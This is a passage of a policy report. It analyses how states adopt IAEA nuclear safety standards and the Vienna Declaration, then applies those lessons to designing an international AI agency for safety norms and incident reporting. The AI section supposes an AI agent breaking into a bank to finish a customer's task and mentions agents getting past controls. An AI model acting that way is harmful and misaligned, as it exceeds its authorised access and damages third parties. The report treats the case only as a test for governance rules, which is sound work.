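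If an EU member does too little to comply with the directive, the European Commission can take it to court, whereas the Declaration's parties can only ask questions at a review meeting. The directive also covers research reactors, fuel factories and spent fuel stores, which are mostly outside the Convention. Every six years, EU regulators must review one another's work on a single technical topic and draw up national plans to address the findings. The first two topics were plant ageing and fire protection. Reviewing one topic in depth makes it harder for a country to give only general answers, and the Convention has no equivalent process.

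EU law still leaves the national regulator to decide what is reasonably practicable, so it does not guarantee that two similar old reactors will get the same upgrades. But a member state that never carried out the assessments would break a law that a court can apply.

### The revision of the IAEA's requirements

The 2011 Action Plan had little effect on compulsory reviews but more on the safety standards. It asked the Commission on Safety Standards to review the standards in light of the accident, and the IAEA revised five requirements documents together. These documents cover governments and regulators, the choice of sites, plant design, plant operation and safety assessment, according to the preface to the IAEA's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities*.

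The revised design standard, SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1), addresses much of what went wrong at Fukushima. It requires the equipment that ultimately prevents an early or large release to have a margin of protection against natural hazards worse than those the designers assumed. The levels of defence must be as independent as practicable, so that one flood does not disable several of them. Plants must also have connections for mobile equipment such as pumps and generators.

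The Declaration asked the Agency to consider adding its principles to the standards, but the Agency had almost finished this revision. Grossi told the delegates on 9 February that the Board would approve key safety documents within weeks. States then adopted the revised standards through their own rules, as usual. China, for example, based its 2016 design code on the new SSR-2/1. It took on detailed duties under its own law that it would probably not have accepted in a treaty, and it remained free to change them.

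### The Declaration since 2015

The parties agreed to report on the principles from the 2017 meeting onwards. They also agreed to compare the technical criteria each country used to apply them, in order to identify key areas for later meetings. The parties reaffirmed the principles at their next review meeting, in 2023. The IAEA has also given the principles special attention in its workshops for officials since 2019, according to its *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024).

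At the Convention on Nuclear Safety meeting in April 2026, the parties recalled their 2023 reaffirmation of the Declaration and noted that national reports "confirmed continued alignment with these principles". The meeting's Summary Report covers the Declaration in three sentences, which name no country that falls short and no reactor that an operator has improved. The parties also chose five common issues for their next reports. Upgrading old plants is not among them, and extreme weather, which can affect old and new plants alike, is the closest to the Declaration's subject.

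Practice changed after Fukushima, but mostly for reasons other than the Declaration. Nearly every party with nuclear plants had reassessed them or promised to before the Declaration existed, as Grossi told the 2015 conference. EU members also have to follow the directive. New reactors would probably have met much of the objective anyway, because vendors had already designed for it. Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye, the three parties now building their first plants, all chose a Russian model with a core catcher.

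Old reactors outside Europe are therefore the best test. The United States accepted the principle that existing plants need regular comprehensive assessments, but it still does not require the periodic safety review that its foreign reviewers had favoured before the Declaration. The Declaration is worded loosely enough for the United States to maintain that its own oversight is sufficient.

The Declaration has probably changed what governments write in their reports more than what they require of operators. This is still somewhat useful, because a reviewer asking about a particular old plant can now cite a principle that the country has accepted. The amendment might not have achieved much more by now. If ratification had taken as long as it did for the physical protection amendment, it would have entered into force only in December 2025, and mainly for countries that already met its requirements.

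## Explaining why states adopt standards they are free to ignore

States treated the IAEA's safety standards much as they later treated the 2015 Vienna Declaration. In 1995 ElBaradei and colleagues observed that governments would not make the power plant standards binding but used them widely in their own regulations. Scholars have offered at least six explanations for this kind of behaviour, and each leads to different predictions about which states will adopt a standard, what they will adopt and when.

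Political scientists call the spread of policies between countries diffusion. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett distinguished four causes: coercion by powerful outsiders, competition for trade and investment, learning from results elsewhere, and emulation of admired countries. Fabrizio Gilardi's review *Transnational diffusion* defines diffusion as a consequence of interdependence. By that definition, it is not diffusion when two countries write similar rules only because they run the same type of reactor.

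If the explanations are right, adoption should follow these patterns:

| Explanation | Who should adopt most | What they should adopt | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying saves expertise | States with small regulators | Detailed text, including guides | When they start a programme or rewrite their rules |
| Suppliers, lenders and insurers demand it | States that import plants on credit | Whatever the contract lists | Before the contract or loan |
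| An accident anywhere harms the industry everywhere | States with many reactors | Rules on severe accidents | Soon after an accident |
| Regulators carry home what they wrote | States active on the committees | Standards their officials worked on | Soon after publication |
| Adoption buys legitimacy | States whose safety others doubt | Visible texts, such as treaties and laws | When others are watching |
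| Soft rules cost little | Nearly all states | Non-binding texts first, and cheap duties before expensive ones | Soon after the text opens |

### Borrowing expertise

In a 2006 book on pension and health reform in Latin America, Kurt Weyland argued that governments short of time and information copy a prominent foreign model instead of comparing all the options. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons also concluded that governments lack the information they would need to learn in a fully rational way, even about economic policy.

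Learning from results is even harder in reactor safety because severe accidents are so rare. If one happened every 10,000 years of reactor operation, the world's 440 or so reactors would have one about every 23 years, and a country with ten reactors would have one every 1,000 years. A regulator can't find out from its own country's accidents which edition of a design standard works best, so it has to rely on the judgement of the people who wrote the standard.

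The demand for the Agency's help fits this explanation. More than 100 states had received help drafting nuclear laws by 2009, according to Tonhauser. In the year to June 2025, the Agency gave 13 states written comments on their laws and trained 64 people from 59 states at its Nuclear Law Institute, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). It also worked on translating 30 Safety Guides into Chinese, nine into Russian, seven into Spanish and three into French. A government that only wanted to look responsible would have little use for a translated guide. The Chinese translations suggest that copying saves work even for countries with plenty of experts, since China has a large regulator.

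The explanation fits countries with the fewest experts less well, although they have the most to gain from copying standards. A regulator needs engineers to choose the relevant standards, fit them to national law and inspect plants against them, so a very small one may adopt almost nothing, or adopt a text it can't use. Veuchelen (2009) found that some nuclear soft law becomes binding through national law or licensing, but most never does. Copying is probably most useful to countries like the Netherlands, which have enough expertise to use the standards but not enough to write and maintain a full set of their own.

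### Conditions set by lenders, suppliers and insurers

Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier, who studied countries applying to join the European Union, argued in 2004 that outside conditions lead states to adopt rules when the reward is credible and large enough to outweigh the domestic burden of adopting them. A reactor loan worth billions of dollars could be such a reward.

Some lenders require compliance with the standards. EXIM, the American export credit bank, makes nuclear loans on the condition that IAEA safety standards and guides are followed, including those on the country's regulatory regime. Under its older technical rules, the design of a new plant had to incorporate all the IAEA's safety guidelines, while upgrades to an existing plant had to do so only as far as practical. A recommendation that a Safety Guide words as "should" could therefore become a firm condition of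 a loan.

Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Common Approaches for Officially Supported Export Credits* (2024), other export credit agencies should compare nuclear projects with the Convention on Nuclear Safety and relevant IAEA standards, and the projects should meet those standards. But the recommendation is itself soft law, and in exceptional cases an agency may finance a project that falls short if it reports its reasons to the other agencies. The public sees only aggregated information about these cases.

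The timing of the US Ex-Im Bank's guidelines limits how much such conditions can explain. Farrell (2016) listed 12 places where the bank had nuclear experience, including Mexico, Spain and Taiwan. The bank first issued its nuclear guidelines in October 1995, according to its *Nuclear Procedures and Guidelines*. By then, Mexico, Spain and Taiwan had finished every power reactor they have ever operated.

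World Bank lending can explain even less about why states adopted the standards. The Bank made its only nuclear loan, $40 million for Italy's Garigliano plant, in 1959, before the IAEA had published its first transport regulations or basic radiation standards. It formally banned nuclear lending in 2013 and lifted the ban in June 2025, according to Nuclear News' *World Bank and IAEA partnership at one year* (2026). *Nuclear Energy*, the Bank's web page on its new policy, describes the partnership with the IAEA as a way to draw on the Agency's standards. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, noted that the Bank still had to identify which standards would guide its work. Future loans could provide a fairer test of the Bank's influence if researchers record whether borrowers change their rules before applying.

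Russia, which is not an OECD member, is lending Bangladesh and Egypt most of the cost of their first nuclear power plants. Western lenders' conditions therefore do not apply to some of the newcomers they would be expected to influence most.

Suppliers have also set a condition, though a weak one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* lists 12 companies that adopted the voluntary code on reactor exports. Under the 2013 text, vendors expect a buyer's country to be a party to the Convention before they sign a contract. Under the 2015 text, they expect it to be an "active" party but also accept a country that has indicated it intends to become one.

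When the companies announced the code in 2011, Space War's *Nuclear plant firms adopt landmark code of conduct* reported that this condition would rule out Iran and North Korea. Yet Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, agreed in 2014 to build two more reactors in Iran, which is still outside the Convention. Rosatom's subsidiary Rusatom Overseas is on the list of companies that adopted the code, but no Chinese vendor is. The Carnegie Endowment suspended the project in 2016. *A common high standard for nuclear power plant exports* (Perkovich and Radzinsky, 2013) pointed out that no single international regime covers all the risks of exporting reactors, so a company that ignores the code risks little beyond its reputation.

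Buyers have also joined the Convention without this pressure. Bangladesh and Türkiye did so in 1995, long before they ordered plants. The United Arab Emirates joined in 2009, a few months before it chose a South Korean vendor and two years before the vendors adopted their code.

There is less evidence on insurers. Under the international treaties on nuclear liability, an operator has to pay for damage up to a limit whether or not it was at fault, so compliance with IAEA standards is no defence. An insurer could still charge safer plants lower premiums. The mutual insurer of American nuclear operators has done this, but it used ratings from the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Decker and Rauhut, writing about protection against theft and sabotage, proposed reducing liability for companies that follow good practice, which suggests that insurance did not already reward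 such companies well.

Liability treaties protect suppliers' money directly, so their spread helps show how much commercial pressure matters. EXIM expects borrowers' countries to join them. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Supplier Community Approach*, vendors also want national law to make the operator alone liable. If such demands were the main reason states adopt standards, these treaties should have spread at least as widely as the Convention. But according to the IAEA, in mid-2025 the main global liability treaty, from 1963, had 47 parties and its 1997 version had 17, while the Convention had 96. Most western European countries belong to a separate liability treaty, but a gap remains even when they are counted. Commercial pressure can reinforce a decision to adopt, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause.

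### Fear of someone else's accident

Joseph Rees called American nuclear companies "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book of that title. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies saw that another company's mistake could close their own plants, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Their fear was reasonable, as Italy later shut its remaining plants after a referendum prompted by Chernobyl, and Germany closed eight reactors within months of Fukushima.

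Major accidents seem to prompt states to adopt new rules. States adopted two treaties within months of Chernobyl, although Three Mile Island had led only to guidelines on the same subjects. After the Fukushima accident, South Korea created an independent regulator in 2011 and Japan did so in 2012.

This explanation fits companies better than governments. If it held for governments, those with many reactors would have been the keenest on strict rules for everyone, but they opposed binding standards during the Convention's negotiation. The United States, with the largest fleet, led the opposition to the Swiss amendment. Among companies, practically every operator of a nuclear power plant belongs to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded after Chernobyl, whose members review one another's plants.

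Even the timing is ambiguous, because an accident also reveals technical faults and alarms voters. The IAEA's revisions after Fukushima addressed specific problems, such as floods that disable several safety systems at once, which suggests learning from the accident. But a government that wanted to protect its industry's reputation could well have adopted the same revisions.

### Regulators at the drafting table

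Peter Haas argued in 1992 that international communities of experts shape what governments believe and do. In *A New World Order* (2004), Anne-Marie Slaughter described networks of national officials who bring common solutions back to their own governments. The Agency evidently expected a similar effect when it opened its committees to all member states.

American officials help write many of the standards, yet the US regulator adopts them selectively, while newcomer countries with few people on the committees often adopt much more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if states adopted standards because they helped write them, but it doesn't refute that explanation, because established regulators already have rules of their own. A fairer test would compare a country's adoption of standards its officials worked on with its adoption of the others. The committees' membership lists and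 comment tables would provide much of the data, but nobody seems to have made this comparison.

National rules can also shape the standards. Officials may write their country's existing rule into an IAEA standard, and the country then complies without changing anything. If a national regulation closely matches a standard, a researcher therefore needs to know which came first.

### Adopting a standard to look responsible

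In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt structures that others expect of them, even if their daily work does not change. In a 1993 article Martha Finnemore showed a similar pattern among states, whose governments set up science policy offices after UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, promoted them, whether or not they had much science to manage. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* links this approach with the one about experts, since both trace policies to expert communities and international organisations.

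The Convention's membership partly supports this view. Of its 98 parties, 61 have no nuclear power plants, and many of those take little part in the reviews. Liberia, which has no reactors, joined in the year to June 2025. A government with no plants to regulate can gain a reputation for responsibility with little effort, but it may also want training or information about a neighbour's plants. The Agency also uses workshops and an annual treaty event to encourage states to join, so some may have joined simply because they were invited.

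The spread of independent nuclear regulators may partly reflect a wider trend. In a 2011 statistical study of regulatory agencies in 48 countries and 16 sectors, Jacint Jordana, David Levi-Faur and Xavier Fernández-i-Marín found that the independent agency model spread between sectors as well as between countries. A government that separated its nuclear regulator from its energy ministry might have been copying its own telecommunications reform as much as following an IAEA requirement.

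### The Code of Conduct and the price of a promise

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in a 2000 article on hard and soft law, argued that states choose non-binding texts because they are easier to negotiate, take away less sovereignty and are easier to adjust when knowledge changes. The IAEA's Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources looks like a good example, since a government supports it simply by writing a letter to the Director General.

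Tonhauser counted the Code as a success because far more states had committed to it than had joined the Convention over the same years. The Agency was trying to spread good practice quickly, and it could put a common text before governments without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. Half the world's states responded within six years.

| | Code of Conduct | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|
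| Open to states since | 2003 | 1994 |
| New supporters or parties, 2003 to early 2009 | 94 | 10 |
| Countries directly concerned | Nearly all | About 30 with power plants |
| Latest total | 153 in August 2025 | 98 in April 2026 |

The comparison is weak because the Convention had a nine-year head start, and about fifty states had already joined it, including nearly all those with power reactors. India, the last state with power reactors to join, did so in 2005. By 2009 the treaty covered every country with an operating nuclear power plant, while only about half the countries that use radioactive sources supported the Code.

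In later figures, the Code's lead over the Convention in new members also fell, from more than nine to one to less than two to one. The IAEA counted 153 supporters of the Code in August 2025, 59 more than in early 2009. The Convention grew from 61 parties in April 2008 to 98 in April 2026, according to the summary of the Convention on Nuclear Safety meeting.

Another of Tonhauser's figures counts against his conclusion. The treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material gained 47 states in the same period, nearly five times as many as the Convention. Both are binding, so legal form can't explain the difference. It probably comes from the subject, because governments were especially worried about nuclear terrorism after September 2001. The Code benefited from the same worry, and the G8 group of large economies supported the effort in June 2003.

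Whether states commit to a standard depends on its cost as well as its legal form. In 2017 the IAEA approved guidance on managing disused radioactive sources, which supplements the Code and is also non-binding. The IAEA reports that 75 countries have committed to the guidance, about half as many as have committed to the Code. The guidance is newer, but support for it has also grown more slowly than support for the Code did, perhaps because a government that commits to it has to find somewhere to put old sources and someone to pay for them.

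### From paper to practice

Tonhauser described successful "adherence to and implementation of" soft law, but his figures cover only states' commitments. A state that supports the Code may still have no law to enforce it. The NTI (2023), an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, warned that weak legal requirements left "frighteningly low" barriers to a terrorist seeking a radioactive source.

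The Philippines accepted one part of the international system well before another. At a seminar reported in VCDNP's *Expanding Access to Peaceful Uses*, an official from its nuclear research institute described the domestic benefits of committing to the Code. The institute both promoted and regulated nuclear technology, a combination that the IAEA's standards on independence discourage. The country could support the Code by sending a letter, but it needed legislation, money and staff to separate the two roles, and it passed an act creating a separate regulator only in 2025.

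Laws are not always enforced, as India's thousands of unregistered X-ray facilities showed. Operators can also meet standards that their governments have not yet adopted, as happened in Europe. Counting a country's regulations can therefore overstate or understate its safety.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance with IAEA standards could therefore mean either that the standards changed states' practices or that they described what states were already doing.

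Linking adoption to fewer accidents is harder still. If a standard halved the risk of a severe accident from one in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 20,000, the world would have one about every 45 years instead of every 23. Researchers would need a century or more of data to be confident of the difference. They can instead measure radiation doses or unplanned shutdowns, but better training or newer equipment can improve those figures without any change in the rules.

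### Newcomers and established nuclear states

Saving expertise best explains why newcomers adopt detailed requirements, because less would often satisfy their other motives. A country can impress its neighbours by joining a treaty, for example, without adopting detailed rules on emergency generators. But a country can have several motives at once. The United Arab Emirates promised full transparency and the highest safety standards in its 2008 nuclear policy, so it was plainly trying to reassure foreign governments as well as learn from them. Lenders and suppliers can add a deadline. For countries with no plans for a reactor, encouragement from the Agency and how little joining demands of them may be enough to explain their decision.

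Established nuclear states have their own experts and need foreign loans less. They endorse IAEA texts because soft rules are easy to accept, but that does not explain why they sometimes change their own regulations to match. Accidents account for some of those changes, and committee work may account for others. How easily a state can change its domestic rules also matters, though none of the six explanations includes it. This helps explain why Britain can adopt an IAEA idea more easily than the United States.

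The evidence cannot show whether states adopt standards after an accident because they have learned from it or because they are concerned about their reputation. Nor can it show how often a regulator adopts a standard because its own staff helped write it. GAO asked the Convention's parties whether the treaty was useful, but no comparable survey seems to have asked regulators why they adopted particular standards. If asked, regulators might favour the more flattering reasons. Drafting files would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether officials started work before or after a loan application, an accident or a committee meeting.

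## Designing an international AI agency that sets safety norms

Politicians and technology executives have been calling for an "IAEA for AI" since 2023. Many of them have the Agency's inspectors in mind, but the phrase can also mean a body that writes safety norms, as the Agency does for reactors and radiation sources. The two jobs need different powers and can fail in different ways:

| | Writing safety norms | Verifying limits |
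|---|---|---|
| Nuclear counterpart | Safety standards | Safeguards inspections |
| Typical product | A rule on testing models or reporting incidents | A finding that a country has kept to an agreed limit on computing power |
| Access needed | Expert advice and reports from governments | Data centres, chip records and perhaps the models |
| Likely failure | Governments weaken the text or ignore it | A government hides something |

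### What the proposals ask for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They described an authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, demand audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies used the systems. They did not explain who would write the standards. Altman repeated the comparison on a world tour that June, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea of a watchdog, according to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a Singapore research school.

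In 2021, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues instead outlined four institutions that would divide the work. One would set norms for advanced AI, help governments apply them, and possibly monitor compliance.

In *Can a dual mandate be a model* (2023), Law and Ho asked what AI governance could learn from the IAEA's dual mission to promote nuclear technology and control it. They cited two studies that point to a danger in combining the two. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in 2014 for some IAEA assistance.

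The IAEA sets safety standards and verifies compliance with the non-proliferation treaty, but much of the debate about an AI agency treats these two jobs as one. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, describes the Agency as "setting standards and conducting inspections" to make sure that nations comply with the treaty, although the inspectors who enforce the treaty do not check the safety standards. Wasil's case studies, on Iran, Syria and Russia, all concern verification and enforcement.

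Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) deals only with verification. She looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the Agency uses in safeguards. She considered a public database of news, company announcements and research papers highly feasible because building one requires nobody's consent. Compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware scored low because no existing authority could demand them. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* covers both standard-setting and verification. He suggests that countries negotiate minimum safety and security standards and have an agency audit everyone with very large amounts of computing power for compliance.

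*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz names ten that discuss the IAEA as a model, and describes verification as a dominant theme in the proposals for institutions and agreements. Only seven works appear in her section on domestic safety regulation, and they look mainly at national bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. She does not discuss the Convention on Nuclear Safety or the transport regulations, although these are the closest nuclear precedents for international safety norms.

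### The diplomatic position in late 2026

At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which was not intended to produce a treaty, as GDN Online reported.

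World leaders calling for international AI oversight have asked for norms at least as much as for inspectors. In September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which concerns the most capable models. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission joined in asking for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) said the proposed body would set safety standards with UN backing, and also mentioned shared incident reporting. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson's *The Group Chat Where World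 Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (2026).

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, six countries and ten companies signed it at first, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak. The call is open to new signatories, and two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders.

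The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It is weaker on incidents, where the signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration does not define a serious incident, set a deadline or name anyone to receive the reports.

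On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His proposals included common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries in applying the rules (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

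Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The American government has preferred to rely mainly on self-regulation. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement on that basis, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

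### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Many critics think AI and nuclear technology differ too much for the comparison to help. Hatz lists their reasons: software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies dominate AI development, and the technology changes faster than institutions can respond. AI also has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a single class of weapon. Finally, governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

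Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, reply that computing is a physical process that needs chips, buildings and electricity. They also point out that the IAEA deals with a wide range of nuclear technology, including its use in medicine and farming. Brundage thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear material because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. Hatz defends the comparison because, even if a nuclear policy would fail for AI, finding out why is useful.

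Most of this argument is about verification. A hidden data centre would be a serious problem for an agency enforcing a limit on computing power, but it would hardly matter to a committee drafting a rule on incident reports. Safety norms do not always require a catastrophe, either. The IAEA published its first transport regulations in 1961 without a famous transport disaster to prompt them, although states did not agree to the Convention until Chernobyl prompted them to.

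Other differences between AI and nuclear technology matter more for norms. A nuclear regulator can refuse a licence, so there is usually somebody to apply an IAEA standard. Most countries have no authority that must approve an AI model before its release, and few have enough officials who could judge one. The science of AI risk is also less settled, and nobody has a unit for how dangerous a model is. Scientists argue about the effects of small radiation doses, but they agree on how to measure a dose, so a nuclear standard can set a limit of 20 millisieverts.

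### A norm on reporting serious incidents

A rule on reporting incidents avoids part of this difficulty, because officials can recognise a break-in without agreeing on how to measure a model's capabilities. At Bridgetown, someone asked Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents (systems that act on their own) hacked a Barbadian bank, and she thought it should. The same hypothetical case can be used to test a reporting rule.

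Suppose a customer in one country gives a task to an agent from a developer in another, and the agent breaks into the bank to complete it. The bank notices strange activity in its systems, while the developer's logs show what the agent did. The agency could divide a norm for such cases between three texts:

| Text | Content | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Each party makes its developers report serious incidents and warns the states affected | The parties, by amendment |
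| Requirement | The developer shall report within 48 hours of learning of the incident | The member states |
| Guide | Examples of serious incidents and near misses, and a standard form | The head of the agency |

The 48-hour deadline comes from the IAEA's 1960 rules, which gave assisted states that long to report a major incident. Ortega, in a work Hatz reviews, recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report. That would help their staff react quickly, but if each company wrote its own list, the same break-in could count as a serious incident at one and a routine fault at another. The agency's guide should therefore set a minimum list for all developers.

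### Who approves the norms

At the IAEA, committees of government nominees decide whether a draft standard goes forward, which involves national regulators in writing rules they will later have to apply. An AI agency could set up similar committees, but many governments would have no specialist to send, and the people who know most about how an AI agent got past its controls tend to work for the company that built it.

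Companies should therefore help with the drafting, as the nuclear transport industry does, but without a vote. Suppose they propose that an incident is serious only if it causes losses of more than $1 million. The rule would be easy to apply, but it would leave out a case where an agent entered the bank and took nothing, the kind of near miss Guterres wants countries to learn from. Officials could argue against the threshold only if they knew of enough such cases, so they would need independent advice. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Guterres says gives all countries the same evidence, could provide some of that advice.

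Writing standards quickly enough is a harder problem. The latest transport regulations took four years, while AI companies may release new models within weeks of each other. Leaving the details to guides would not be enough by itself, because even without the Board's approval, the IAEA's minimum times for producing a guide add up to about 28 months. A developer that released a model every two months would release 14 in that time.

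The head of an AI agency could instead issue a provisional guide within six weeks. The guide would lapse after a year unless the committees confirmed it. If AI agents began passing stolen passwords to one another, for example, the agency could add this to the list of reportable incidents without reopening the requirement. But countries with small delegations already struggle to comment in time at the IAEA, and this process would give them even less time.

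Backovsky and Bryson would give the agency's staff considerable independence. They base this partly on their experience with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments founded in 2020. The partnership's terms of reference excluded developing high-level norms, at the Trump administration's insistence. The partnership left its experts to choose their own projects, and the experts mostly sat in the audience at the first two annual meetings, cut off from the governments they were supposed to advise. A new agency would need an explicit mandate to write norms, and governments would need to tell its experts what help they need.

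The IAEA showed its independence in 2003, when its director general contradicted US claims about nuclear weapons in Iraq. That dispute was over a question of fact, though. When an agency's staff write norms, too much independence can lose them the support of the governments that have to adopt the text. For an AI agency, it seems better to let staff issue provisional guides on their own and leave lasting rules to member states.

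Rivalry between the United States and China might be less of an obstacle here than elsewhere. As Brundage notes, people generally don't want AI to go rogue or to help somebody make a biological weapon. The two governments might agree fairly easily that developers should report such incidents, but they might disagree about how much of each report the other government may read.

### What help could carry conditions

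The IAEA's standards bind a state most clearly when it accepts the Agency's help. An AI agency could similarly offer training, testing tools or computing power under agreements that require the recipient to report incidents, following the current edition of the agency's reporting norm and any later one. Participants at Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI models, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build their AI capacity.

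In the bank case, Barbados would then have a duty to report, but the developer's home country, which would have the logs, would not. Nuclear assistance agreements have the same weakness, but it would matter more for AI because a few rich countries that need no help develop most frontier models.

To reach those countries, the agency would have to control something they or their companies want. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace", under which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict essential inputs to states that stay out. This might influence countries that import advanced chips, but it would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of them and whose government already controls their export. The arrangement could also widen the gap between rich and poor countries, as critics have long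 complained the nuclear regime does.

Information about incidents is a weaker incentive, but an agency could offer it from the start. It could reserve its detailed technical analyses for states whose developers report their own incidents. Urgent warnings should still go to everyone, because withholding one from Barbados would punish a bank's customers for a foreign government's decision.

An AI agency would also have a reason to separate assistance from norm-setting. An agency that provides computing power will want people to use it, and might hesitate to publish a norm that slows them down. The IAEA combines promotion and standard-setting, although it tells governments in its own standards to keep promotion and regulation apart. Putting assistance and norm-setting in two departments with separate budgets would reduce this conflict, though the departments would still share a director.

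### Which existing rules could make the norm compulsory

The IAEA's transport regulations became binding because treaties on shipping, aviation and land transport incorporated them. No similar treaty covers AI models, which can cross borders without inspection, and the closest substitute is the law of a large market.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code that helps them comply sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. If the EU accepted the agency's form and definitions, a developer could send the same report to the EU and the agency. Developers would benefit from common wording, much as airlines benefit from a common label on radioactive packages, and so would have a reason to support it.

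Like a country that cites an IAEA standard, the EU would have to choose between citing a fixed edition and citing whichever edition is current. It could compromise by automatically adopting each new version of the agency's form and list of incidents while keeping its own deadlines and penalties.

Macron told the Bridgetown summit that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed a similar plan in 2023. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met common standards, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Either approach could affect Google and Meta, which have not signed the Paris Call but sell in countries that have. It could also start a trade dispute with the United States, so governments would probably find it easier to begin with a narrow condition,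 such as incident reporting, than with a full set of safety rules.

Buyers can impose conditions too. Mottley would make it a condition of sale that governments can cut off an AI model in an emergency. A bank could similarly write the 48-hour deadline into its contract with an AI company. This would not help in the example if the bank had never bought anything from the agent's developer. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may also never find out about the break-in, so the norm would have to cover whoever operates the agent as well.

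### How states should report

Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety normally report every three years, which is too slow for a warning about an AI agent that may be attacking other banks. An AI treaty would need alerts within days and a separate yearly report on how well each country's system worked. The report could give the number of alerts, how long each took to arrive and what the authorities did about them. Other governments could then send written questions, as they do under the Convention.

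The norm must also specify which state reports. The customer, the developer, the data centre and the bank may be in four different countries. Under the Convention, Russia and Ukraine could not agree on who should report on a single plant. The simplest rule would make the developer's home state responsible for reporting and let any affected state file its own report, with neither report counting as an admission of liability. Many countries would first have to choose an authority to receive the reports, which in small countries could be an existing cybersecurity office.

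A government can report only what it knows and is willing to reveal. This limit also affected the reviews of Japan before Fukushima. An AI agency could check official reports against a public database like the one Krawec proposes. If a newspaper described the Barbados break-in and no government had reported it, the agency could ask why. Employees could also provide information, since governments that signed the Paris Call promised whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

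A full report could teach criminals how to repeat the break-in or show a rival country what the model can do. The agency could publish a short notice and share the technical details only with the authorities that need them. It should also avoid ranking countries by how many incidents they report. A country with forty reports may simply have better monitoring than a country with two, and a ranking would give officials a reason to report less.

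Krawec lists incident reports among the information that companies could volunteer, and rates such a scheme as moderately feasible because it depends on their consent. The scheme could begin before a treaty existed, but the company with the most embarrassing incident would have the strongest reason not to report it.

### What should follow absence

A party that files no report under the Convention faces few consequences. This is tolerable because the parties that failed to report in 2026 had no nuclear power plants. An AI treaty might have a hundred members and still not cover most frontier development if the United States and China stayed out.

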